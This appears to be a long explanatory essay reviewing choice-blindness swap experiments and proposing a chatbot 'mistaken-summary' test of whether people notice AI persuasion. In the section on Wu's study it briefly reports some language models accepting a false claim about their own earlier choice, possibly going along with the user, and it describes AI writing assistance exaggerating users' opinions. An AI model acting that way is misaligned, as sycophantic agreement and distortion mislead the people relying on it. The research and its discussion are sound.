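Researchers could avoid the problems with memory by telling Ruth that she started at 45. Hessler and colleagues tried something similar with a third group of students. Before these students gave their final rating, an experimenter read out their earlier answer on television violence and asked them to confirm it. Their final ratings differed from their earlier answers by 1.72 points on average, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 in the two groups without a reminder. So the reminder reduced the measured change by about a third.

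Hessler and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to appear consistent, perhaps because the experimenter was sitting in front of them. They also acknowledge that students may have found it hard to ignore the earlier number when choosing a new one. The reminder may also have made the final rating more accurate. A student who sees that they chose 8 when they felt "fairly sure" can use the scale the same way again, which would remove some of the random difference between the two ratings. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but each is a reason to keep the earlier answer hidden until people have given their final rating, not just until they have answered the questions about awareness.

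Even if nobody shows Ruth her earlier answer, it might affect what she says later, because she may be reluctant to move far from the 45 she first gave. We can't tell from Hessler and colleagues' study whether this happens, because all of their students gave an initial rating. A control group only partly solves the problem. If giving a first rating makes people resist changing their answer only when someone argues with them, it will reduce the difference between the groups.

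A first rating can also undermine the counterfactual question. When Ruth is asked what she would have said without the conversation, she can repeat the 45 she typed ten minutes ago. Her guess may then be accurate, and the attribution gap small, only because she remembers her first rating.

Researchers can check for both problems by randomly choosing half of the persuaded group and half of the control group to skip the first rating. If the experimental effect is 10 points among people who gave a first rating and 13 among people who didn't, giving the first rating may have reduced the effect by 3 points. They can compare the attribution gap in the same way. The check needs many people, though. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even with 500 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval around that 3-point difference would run from about −1 to 7.

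## Testing whether people notice that their answer was swapped

Researchers can test Ruth for choice blindness with a swap trial, in which they show her a false answer as if it were hers, instead of asking her to recall her earlier answer.

In a swap trial, researchers know what each person originally answered, so they can tell when a particular participant explains an answer he or she never gave. Most tests of self-knowledge don't allow this kind of individual check. In the stockings experiment, for example, the influence of position showed up only as a pattern across many shoppers, so nobody could say which of them had given the wrong reason.

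### How the experiment works

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the procedure with photographs of women's faces. Its 120 participants each saw 15 pairs.

1. **Choice.** The experimenter holds up two photographs and the participant points to the more attractive face. Some participants have two seconds to look, some have five, and some take as long as they like.
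2. **Secret swap.** On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter uses a card trick. Behind each photograph is a hidden copy of the other one, and the experimenter slides the hidden card across the table. The participant picks up the face they rejected.
3. **Request for reasons.** The participant looks at the picture and explains why they chose it. The experimenter also asks for reasons on three unswapped pairs, for comparison.
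4. **Detection during the task.** The researchers count any sign of noticing, including a vague remark that something went wrong with the choice.
5. **Detection afterwards.** An interviewer asks what the participant thought of the experiment, then whether anything was odd, then whether there was anything strange about the pictures. Those who still mention nothing hear about an imaginary experiment with swapped faces and say whether they would notice.
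6. **Debriefing.** The researchers reveal the swaps and ask whether the participant noticed anything like that. Anyone who says yes goes through the pictures and picks out the suspicious ones.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later report, including doubtful ones, raised the total to no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Among people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a swap in the imaginary experiment.

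Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Raters who didn't know which were which found them equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some reasons must have been confabulation, because they mentioned something that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Other participants accepted the swap but gave reasons that fit the face they had originally chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the swapped picture wasn't smiling.

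### What counts as noticing

The 13% and the 26% come from the same experiment, and the gap is much wider in others. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 18.9% of 238 swaps at the time, and the figure rose to 60.9% when the researchers included later reports. Among the adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection was about 10% during the task and 55 to 58% afterwards.

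Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, show that the share of people who report noticing a swap depends heavily on how they are asked. They repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, with five swaps each. Twelve people (37.5%) noticed at least one swap during the task. When a questionnaire then asked whether there had been any problems, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to 75%. Finally, the researchers told participants that one group had seen swapped faces and another had not, and 81% said they were in the swapped group.

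Some of those late reports probably came from people who had noticed a swap but kept quiet, and others from people who guessed after a hint. Taya and colleagues couldn't separate the two because every participant had swaps, so they couldn't measure how many people would report swaps without having had any. Asking people who had no swaps the same final questions would measure this. Suppose 81% of the swapped group and 30% of the unswapped group say yes. If people who noticed nothing guess yes at the same rate in both groups, the share of the swapped group who noticed is (81 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30), or about 73%.

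Researchers also disagree about how hard to look for awareness. Johansson and colleagues accept that they would have caught more swaps by asking people after each pair whether this was the face they chose. They have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, but they wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. By Newell and Shanks's standard, spontaneous remarks are an insensitive test of awareness. They are still the more realistic test for everyday persuasion, since nobody asks Ruth whether her opinion is the one she started with. Researchers who want to show that she *couldn't* have known also need to ask directly.

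Noticing one swap makes people more watchful, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated a rate that excludes everything after a person's first detection. In an earlier computer version with five swaps, this lowered the rate from 32% to 20%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often an unsuspecting person notices, but calculating it discards much of the data from the most observant participants, so researchers should report both. People can still miss swaps after noticing one, as did seven of the 12 people in Singapore who noticed a swap during the task.

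### Swapping moral and political opinions

People have no prior opinion of a stranger's face and may not care which one they picked, so they ought to be more likely to notice a swap in their opinions about right and wrong. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this by stopping 160 people in a park and asking them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies.

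A lightly glued slip covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Their marks stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to. Participants then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings. Before each explanation, the experimenter summed up the participant's position ("so you do agree that..."), so careless reading is unlikely to explain what followed.

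Participants corrected 41% of the swaps immediately and just under half in total, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two swaps. The opinions involved in the missed swaps were fairly strong, since an undetected swap changed the answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

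Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, then tested whether swaps could affect votes. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish general election, participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated 12 policies that divided the two. While 113 of them filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a copy with answers that placed them in the opposite coalition, then stuck it over the original. They explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them and asked them to explain the total and say again how they would vote.

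Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total. Among 47 people who discussed their real answers, the movement was 1.7 millimetres. One in ten of the people with altered answers switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

Hall and colleagues' headline figure, that 48% of voters were willing to consider changing sides, is less convincing because it includes the 12% of voters who were undecided both before and after. The movement also doesn't come from missed swaps alone. The voters had watched a researcher count their answers and had then defended the result, so those who trusted the count had good reason to wonder whether they were backing the wrong side.

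Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. In Buenos Aires, 56 people noticed 40% of the swaps they discussed, a rate similar to that in the moral survey. None of those who supported a candidate changed sides, whereas five or six would have at the Swedish rate. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants missed 55% of swaps. Of those with swapped answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

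Differences in measurement may explain part of the contrast. Rieznik and colleagues counted changes of candidate, which would miss voters who became less sure without switching. Their website also told people that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed, whatever they had answered, and this was less persuasive than a sum done on paper in front of the voter. Argentine voters were also sharply divided over the outgoing government. Several told the researchers that the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs, and about half of the unmoved Swedes gave a similar reason, citing their ideology or past votes.

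Results from the United States fit the Argentine pattern better. In the weeks before the 2016 election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020, *Depolarizing American voters*) had people compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience. The researchers moved many of the one-sided answers towards the middle. In New York, the 69 people with altered forms corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% justified an overall score that was nearly always labelled "open-minded". But this group rated the two candidates' competence as leaders no differently from the control group. An online version with 498 people also found no effect on overall preference. Clinton and Trump supporters in the online version corrected almost exactly the same number of altered answers, about 2.3 out of five.

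People in Sweden, Argentina and the US have failed to notice that their answers were swapped, but the effect on votes has not appeared in all three countries. People can accept a false record of several specific opinions without changing the broader judgement that those opinions supposedly support.

### How long the false answer lasts

The specific opinions do seem to change. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which participants rated 12 policies on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. All participants read out and confirmed each answer, and half also explained it. Everyone rated the same policies again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

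Participants accepted about half of the swaps. For the accepted swaps, the table shows the average movement towards the false answer on a 100-point scale, with both experiments combined.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed the false answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

These figures may be biased, because participants in effect chose which swaps to accept. They accepted more swaps where they felt less sure, and unsure answers may drift anyway. Comparing all the swapped answers, corrected or not, with the unswapped ones is safer, since the tablet swapped answers at random. On that comparison, the swap still made a difference of 4.6 points after a week in the first experiment and 7.3 in the second, so the lasting change looks real. If corrected swaps had no effect, the accepted half must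 account for the whole difference, which works out at about 9 and 15 points per accepted swap.

The evidence that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect is weaker. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of swaps, against 45% for those who didn't, so the people who still accepted a false answer may have been an unusual group. Across all swapped answers, explaining added only about three points to the shift towards the false answer a few minutes later, which could be chance. In favour of the effect, the extra shift on accepted swaps appeared in both experiments, and people's initial confidence didn't predict how far they moved. Among people who accepted a false answer, talking about it for longer made no detectable difference to how far they moved, but those who corrected one moved further towards it the longer they had spent on it.

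The effect was shorter-lived with faces. In Singapore, a few minutes after the task, participants gave ratings that had shifted towards the faces the computer had presented as their choices, but the shift was gone about two weeks later. Taya and colleagues collected these ratings in a separate task because participants in earlier experiments had rated the supposedly chosen face first, and the order alone might have raised its score.

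A swap can therefore change the opinion it is meant to test. Anyone adding one to a persuasion study should collect all the opinion ratings first, or use separate participants. They also have to tell participants about the swap at the end and show them their real answers, since otherwise some will leave with a view that the researchers gave them.

### What makes people notice

People are more likely to notice a swap when they were confident in their original answer. In the two policy experiments, their average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for swaps they corrected, but 56 and 58 for swaps they accepted. They gave these ratings before the swap, so the swap can't have influenced them. People also notice more swaps when their opinions are strong. In Buenos Aires, the detection rate rose from 14% for neutral answers to 40% for the most extreme ones. Even so, participants in the moral survey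 missed 31% of swaps when they had marked the very end of the scale.

People's general descriptions of themselves are much less useful. In the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, people who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching swaps. Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at it either. A researcher who wants to know whether Ruth would notice a swap should ask how sure she is about net zero rather than whether she has firm convictions in general.

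The evidence is mixed on whether people notice bigger changes more often. In the moral survey, a reversal turned a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. The strongest opinions therefore moved furthest, so we can't tell whether people noticed because of the strength of their opinion or the size of the change. Among the Swedish voters, the answers people corrected had moved as far as the ones they didn't. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found that participants detected 40.5% of all swaps and about 41% of those that crossed the midpoint of the scale. Hall and colleagues suggest separating the effects of strength and distance by moving every answer the same distance, so that a 9 becomes a 4 and an 8 becomes a 3.

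The setting seems to matter at least as much. American voters corrected 12% of swaps on paper and 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People know that websites can lose data, but they don't expect ink on paper to change. Online participants were also told to take a second look at their answers, which encourages checking, and they did so silently instead of defending each answer aloud. The online study also took place closer to the election. The material can matter too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.

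Careful thinkers may be better at noticing swaps. In the larger policy experiment, people who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers corrected more swaps. Taya and colleagues found no such link, but with 32 participants they could easily have missed one.

Detection rates depend heavily on the procedure, so a rate of 22% in one study and 50% in another doesn't mean that the first group knew their own views less well. Comparisons are only fair between people who went through the same procedure.

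### Noticing without saying so

A participant may see that the answer is wrong and keep quiet. Correcting a researcher can feel rude, and some people will assume that the mistake was theirs. Others may guess that the researcher wants them to play along, which psychologists call a demand effect. In each case, the study would undercount the people who noticed the swap.

In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. A form also lets people correct an answer without much embarrassment, because ticking the wrong box is a common mistake. Those who noticed usually said that they must have misread the question. At the debriefing, people may instead overstate what they noticed, since someone who has just argued against their own opinion has a reason to claim that they had suspected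 something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's news digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up.

Interviews can't fully settle whether participants noticed a swap but were too polite to say so, because they may stay polite in the interview. The Argentine study provides a better check. If politeness were the main cause, people should catch far more swaps when there is no experimenter in the room. They caught 40% in person and 45% online, and online participants also asked to change about 7% of answers that nobody had altered. Politeness therefore seems to have had little effect there. It may explain more of the increase from 12% to 41% among American voters, but those two experiments differed in too many other ways to say how much.

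Some people may partly notice a swap even if they don't correct it. After swapping two of each person's answers, Rieznik and colleagues asked online participants how confident they were in each answer on the screen. Of the 816 people who didn't ask to change either swapped answer, 60% were less confident in both of them than in either of the two unswapped ones. Chance alone would produce that pattern in about one person in six. Part of the difference arose because the swaps put answers close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less confident anyway. But confidence in swapped answers was still lower than in unswapped answers from the same part of the scale (74.2 against 80.4 out of 100).

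Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that part of the brain monitors the explanations people give themselves. A simpler explanation is that people were giving a sensible answer to the question. Someone who had marked 55 and now saw 40 might think it was slightly off but not worth changing, and so report a little less confidence. They would be aware of their doubt without realizing that the answer had been swapped. Under either explanation, counting only corrections would classify these people as completely blind to the swap. Asking how confident people are in both swapped and unswapped answers takes little effort and detects some of what that count misses.

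### Wrong about the answer, or changed by it?

Suppose Ruth marks the net zero policy at 45, the tablet shows her answer as 65, and she explains why she is in favour. Her mistake can be described in two ways.

On the choice-error reading, Ruth is still mildly against the policy but is mistaken about her own opinion, so the reasons she gives support a view she doesn't hold. On the choice-change reading, seeing the 65 and defending it has made her mildly in favour. She knows what she thinks now, but mistakenly believes she thought so all along.

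Choice error would be stronger evidence against the idea that people know their own minds, because it means that they can sincerely misreport a current opinion. It would also be a problem for every experiment on AI persuasion, since all of them treat the final rating as what the person now thinks. If choices change instead, the final rating can still be treated that way. In that case, Ruth knows her current opinion but doesn't know that it changed or what changed it, which is much closer to the failure that people worry about with persuasive AI.

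The shifts that lasted a week are evidence for choice change. If Ruth had only misread her opinion off a screen, her old opinion should return once the screen is gone. This isn't decisive, because she might remember having "said" 65 and repeat it to be consistent. Strandberg and colleagues argue that people work out their attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before. If so, the false answer is misleading evidence about her attitude, and it's reasonable for her to use it. It's then also hard to distinguish remembering a false answer from coming to agree with it.

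Neither reading fits if participants had no settled opinion to lose, but the unswapped answers in the policy experiments are evidence that they did. When participants rated the policies again, those answers had barely moved on average, and only 11 to 17% had crossed the midpoint. Of the swapped answers that participants accepted, 41 to 47% were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer after a week.

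The original view also often seems to survive alongside the new one. Some people described the face they had really chosen, and many were less confident in answers that weren't theirs. A few minutes after people accepted a swap, their average policy rating had moved about halfway to the false answer, as it would if they gave their original answer and the false one equal weight. But the average would be the same if half of them had switched completely and the rest hadn't moved, so it doesn't show how any one person responded.

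The two readings predict different answers to questions that nobody has tampered with. If Ruth has really come to support net zero, she should also be more willing to sign a petition for it or vote for a party that supports it. Swedish voters' intentions did shift in this way, but Americans' overall view of the candidates did not. A study with swap trials can test this by adding at least one such question and comparing the answers with those of people whose forms were left alone.

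## Using answer swaps in studies of AI

The swap experiments on faces, morals and elections did not involve AI. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the method on a task in which people read two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Developers use such choices to train language models.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and the participant had to write down why. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B, and participants couldn't look at the pair again, so they had to rely on memory.

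Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu counted an objection only if the participant wrote that the answer wasn't the one they had chosen, so criticising its quality didn't count.

Wu also checked which answer each justification described. Language models compared the text with both answers, and a manual check followed. The models weren't given information on whether the participant had been counted as noticing the swap. One participant praised a "clear list of steps" that appeared only in the swapped-in answer. Another praised details about Columbus's plans that appeared only in the answer they had originally picked.

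| What the participant wrote | Swap trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit only the original answer | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit only the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications that fit the swapped answer are clear cases of confabulation, but they make up less than a quarter of the 182 swaps that went unnoticed. Wu takes the 69 that fit the original answer as a sign of implicit memory. But these people may simply have settled on their reasons when they made the choice, then typed them out without reading the new page properly. If so, they missed the swap but still knew what they had chosen and why.

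### Why awareness didn't stop the swaps

Wu reports that 40% of participants (20 people) showed some awareness of the swaps, even though 91% of swaps passed without objection. Both can be true because the first figure counts people and the second counts swaps. Eleven people objected at least once, but to only 18 of their 44 swaps. Nine others never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. The remaining 30 showed no awareness.

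As with the late reports in earlier swap experiments, it isn't clear whether those nine noticed the swap at the time. Wu argues that this doesn't matter to developers, since an annotator who notices and stays silent leaves the same wrong record as one who doesn't notice. That is fair for training data, but whether people noticed is the main thing to find out when measuring attributional accuracy.

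The sample is small, with 200 swaps from only 50 people. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that passed (86% to 94%) treats swaps from the same person as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

Participants also had no personal stake in which answer was better. They agreed with the dataset's existing choices only 56% of the time, close to chance, so many of them may have had only a weak preference to begin with. By contrast, people who rated moral statements in the park corrected 41% of swaps immediately. A personal stake may not explain the difference, though. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught 11.1% of swaps when the choice was highly relevant to them and 9.5% when it wasn't.

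Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen language models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had first given only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. These results are not evidence about human self-knowledge. A model could catch the error by rereading its earlier answer, which was still in the text it received, whereas a person has to remember theirs. A model that accepts the false claim may also be going along with the user.

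### When people approve an altered version of their opinion

Something similar to a swap happens without any trickery when people ask an AI to write up their views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People made changes in only 23% of cases. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

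About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when the AI had helped. Röttger and colleagues compared these impressions with what the writers said about themselves and found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate, which suggests that the AI wasn't just conveying strong opinions that the writers had put badly.

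Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. To test whether they accepted the AI's text because they didn't know it could do this, the researchers ran a second study with 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

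Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference, but that may be too strong. The writers knew about a general tendency, but nobody told them that the paragraph in front of them was distorted, and a shift of a few points is hard to spot in one's own case. A trade-off probably explains part of the preference. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs that better preserved the strength of the writer's opinion, the exaggeration fell by about half, but the text also seemed less clear and confident, and the share of writers who preferred it fell from 59% to 49%.

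This differs from choice blindness because nobody hid anything. The writers knew that an AI had produced the paragraph, could compare it with their own and were invited to change it. Someone may approve a paragraph because it's well written, while knowing that it goes a little further than they would. The study found the distortion in readers' impressions and didn't test whether the writers' own opinions changed. It does show that people who get a chance to correct an AI's account of their views may not use it.

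### A mistaken-summary test

A swap test for conversations could use the summaries chatbots already give of what the user has said. If Ruth rated the net zero policy at 45, the chatbot could tell her that she is mildly in favour, at 65, and researchers could check whether she corrects it.

The closest precedent is *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), which showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a line how far they agreed with statements about it. The researchers secretly altered three of each person's answers, and an experimenter then read the answers back aloud. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Only eight people suspected tampering, so correcting an answer doesn't mean that someone realized the researchers had changed it.

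For a test with a chatbot, the procedure could be:

1. Ruth rates eight policies from 0 to 100 and says how sure she is of each rating.
2. A chatbot discusses each policy with her. Its instructions are to ask for her reasons and not to argue.
3. After each discussion, it summarises her position in words and as a number. Six summaries are true and two are wrong, and chance decides which.
4. Ruth chooses between "That's my view", "That isn't what I said" and "I've changed my mind since". Either of the last two lets her enter a new number.
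5. She rates all eight policies again, says whether anything seemed odd, and then learns which summaries were wrong.

The true summaries show how often people object when nothing is wrong. To make sure these summaries are true, researchers should write the sentence stating Ruth's position from a template instead of letting the model phrase it. The rest can run on existing software, such as the open-source platform for interviews led by a language model in *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025). Its interviewer ends by asking people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well the interview summarises their views. Asking this after every summary could pick up doubts that people don't raise as objections.

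The errors should come in several sizes, such as 10, 20 and 40 points, assigned at random. Stille and colleagues found that corrected alterations had moved further along the 96-millimetre line than uncorrected ones (60 millimetres against 49), but they hadn't assigned the distances at random. Studies should also record whether an error moves an answer to the other side of the issue, because a 20-point error turns Ruth from an opponent into a supporter if it moves her answer from 45 to 65, but doesn't change the side of someone whose answer moves from 20 to 40.

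An absurd error can show whether people are reading at all. Software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings has a setting that inserts silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft. Stanley (2024) notes in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that the manufacturer's chief executive said most agencies didn't want the setting. Missing such a sentence suggests that someone wasn't reading, but noticing it is no evidence that they would notice a 20-point error.

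Two wrong summaries per person are probably enough. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, detection rose from 35% for the first altered answer to 47% for the third. That rise could be partly chance, but it's sensible to report results for the first wrong summary separately, because people aren't yet suspicious when they see it.

### Making it easy to object

The buttons matter because people who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped people's choices between photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% afterwards from a sheet showing all the pairs. Nine of the ten people who had reported nothing during the task said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

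Users of real chatbots don't object much either. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied chat logs in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge. About 3 to 6% said that the assistant had misread them, though we can't tell from the logs how often it had.

The buttons also prompt people to check, so researchers can give the buttons to half the participants and only the usual text box to the other half. They can then use the first group to measure how well people catch errors when asked, and the second to measure how often people speak up unprompted.

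### Scoring the answers

Counting corrected errors alone would reward people who object to everything. The score should combine the hit rate (the share of wrong summaries people reject) with the false-alarm rate (the share of true summaries they reject). "I've changed my mind since" belongs in a separate category, because someone who chooses it has accepted the summary as a record of what they said. A standard measure is:

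d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If one group rejects 60% of wrong summaries and 10% of true ones, its d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. If another group rejects 80% of wrong summaries and 40% of true ones, its d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. The second group rejects more wrong summaries but is worse at telling them from true ones.

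With two wrong summaries per person, an individual's hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and d′ is infinite at 0 and 100%. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ for groups, and account for each person giving several answers.

The size of each correction is informative too:

Share of error removed = (number shown − corrected number) ÷ (number shown − original number)

If Ruth originally said 45, sees 65 and corrects it to 50, she has removed 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. Partial corrections may be common. In the film experiment, 64% of the corrected marks were still off in the direction of the alteration, and 19% were off in the other direction. The false answer may have pulled people towards it. But if the original mark was at the end of the line, the corrected mark could only be off in one direction, which would produce some of the same imbalance.

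### What a good score would mean

The mistaken-summary test measures whether people notice and correct a false account of what they said. This is useful to know because a chatbot that misstates Ruth's position may then base its advice on the mistake.

Like other swap tests, this test doesn't measure whether people notice ordinary persuasion. Ruth could reject every wrong summary and still not realise that she had become more favourable after ten minutes of good arguments. She could also accept a wrong summary because she was skimming, yet know exactly which argument had persuaded her. People who catch wrong summaries may also be better at noticing persuasion, but researchers would have to measure both to find out.

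The chatbot in the test shouldn't argue with people, because it might change their opinions. If it had already moved Ruth to 65, a summary that put her at 65 would misstate her earlier rating but match her current opinion. If she accepted the summary, researchers couldn't tell whether she had missed the swap or was agreeing with what she now thought.

### Deceiving people and putting it right

The test involves telling people something false about themselves. The American Psychological Association's standards, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces, allow deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers could avoid deception in part of the test by announcing that some summaries will contain mistakes, which would still show how well people can catch errors when they are looking for them.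 They need deception only to learn what unsuspecting people notice, so it makes sense to run the announced version first and deceive no more people than necessary.

The standards also require researchers to explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes, and to let participants withdraw their data. Before Ruth leaves, she should see her original answer beside the false one for each affected policy, such as 45 beside 65. A general statement that "some summaries were inaccurate" isn't enough. Wu gave participants a written explanation and nobody withdrew, but that study asked which chatbot answer people preferred, and people probably care more about their politics.

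Debriefing participants may not undo the effect of a swap, and false answers have shifted political attitudes for at least a week. According to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024), there is little evidence on whether debriefing repairs people's attitudes and beliefs. Results for false memories are more encouraging. In *Debriefing works* (2023), belief in made-up news stories and false memories of them had both declined a week after a detailed debriefing. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), very few people still held a false memory or belief three days after debriefing. However, 101 of 123 participants answered that follow-up, and those who resented the deception may have been less likely to reply.

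Opinions could be harder to restore. Researchers can tell someone that a news story was invented, but if Ruth thought of good reasons to support net zero while considering the false summary, those reasons are still good after she learns that the summary was false.

Researchers should ask participants to rate the policies again about a week after the debriefing, to check whether the false summaries still affect their opinions. For each wrongly summarised policy, they can measure how far opinions have moved towards the false number. For comparison, they can randomly choose a direction in which each correct summary would have been wrong, and measure movement in that direction. They should include the errors participants caught, because leaving them out would mean comparing different kinds of opinion. If opinions have moved 3 points in the relevant direction on wrongly summarised policies and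 1 point on the others, 2 points of the false summary's effect remain. Researchers should run a small pilot first and decide beforehand how large a remaining effect would make them stop. They should also avoid policies participants are about to vote on, because a correction that takes a week to check could come too late.

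## Testing whether people remember which ideas came from the AI

Ruth could correct every false summary of her opinion and still believe she thought of the heating-bills argument herself. The conversation log shows whether she is right. But if she has forgotten who raised an argument, she will probably still name someone, and with only two candidates she will often be right by luck. A good test therefore has to separate what people remember from what they guess.

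### How people work out where an idea came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard theory of how people use the qualities of a memory to infer its source. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it must have been on the radio.

Memories of things people saw or heard usually contain more sensory detail, and more about the time and place, than memories of things they imagined or worked out, which contain more traces of mental effort. So Ruth will credit the chatbot with the heating-bills point if she remembers seeing it appear on the screen, and herself if she remembers puzzling over it.

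These clues are only right on average, because some thoughts are vivid and some things people read leave hardly any sensory trace. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that people usually make these judgements quickly and without much thought, but check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. People make more errors when they are distracted or rushed, or when the sources resemble each other.

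The clues to where an idea came from are unusually weak in a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's points respond to what Ruth has just typed, and they appear in the same window as her own. She also has to think about the chatbot's points to reply, so her memory of them will include some of her own thinking.

Effort can mislead people about who came up with an idea, even when the effort has nothing to do with the idea. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while doing an unrelated task, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed more of their partner's answers as their own when they had been exerting themselves during the puzzle and relaxed as the solution appeared.

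Psychologists use the term "unconscious plagiarism" for sincerely claiming another person's idea as your own. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested what makes it more likely. Students in groups of four took turns suggesting new uses for objects such as a brick. They then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas. A week later, 27 students tried to list only the ideas they had originally suggested. On average, they wrongly claimed about 2.7 of the 24 other people's ideas they had improved (11%), but only 0.3 of the 12 they hadn't returned to (2%).

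Students who only imagined the ideas being used didn't claim significantly more of them as their own, so thinking about an idea again isn't enough to produce the effect. Perfect and Stark suggest that improving an idea feels like inventing one, so people later confuse the two. This is worrying for conversations with AI, because people often rework a chatbot's suggestions.

### What people remember a week after working with a chatbot

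Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, ran the most direct test so far. Their final sample was 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant produced five ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, with each idea written as one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

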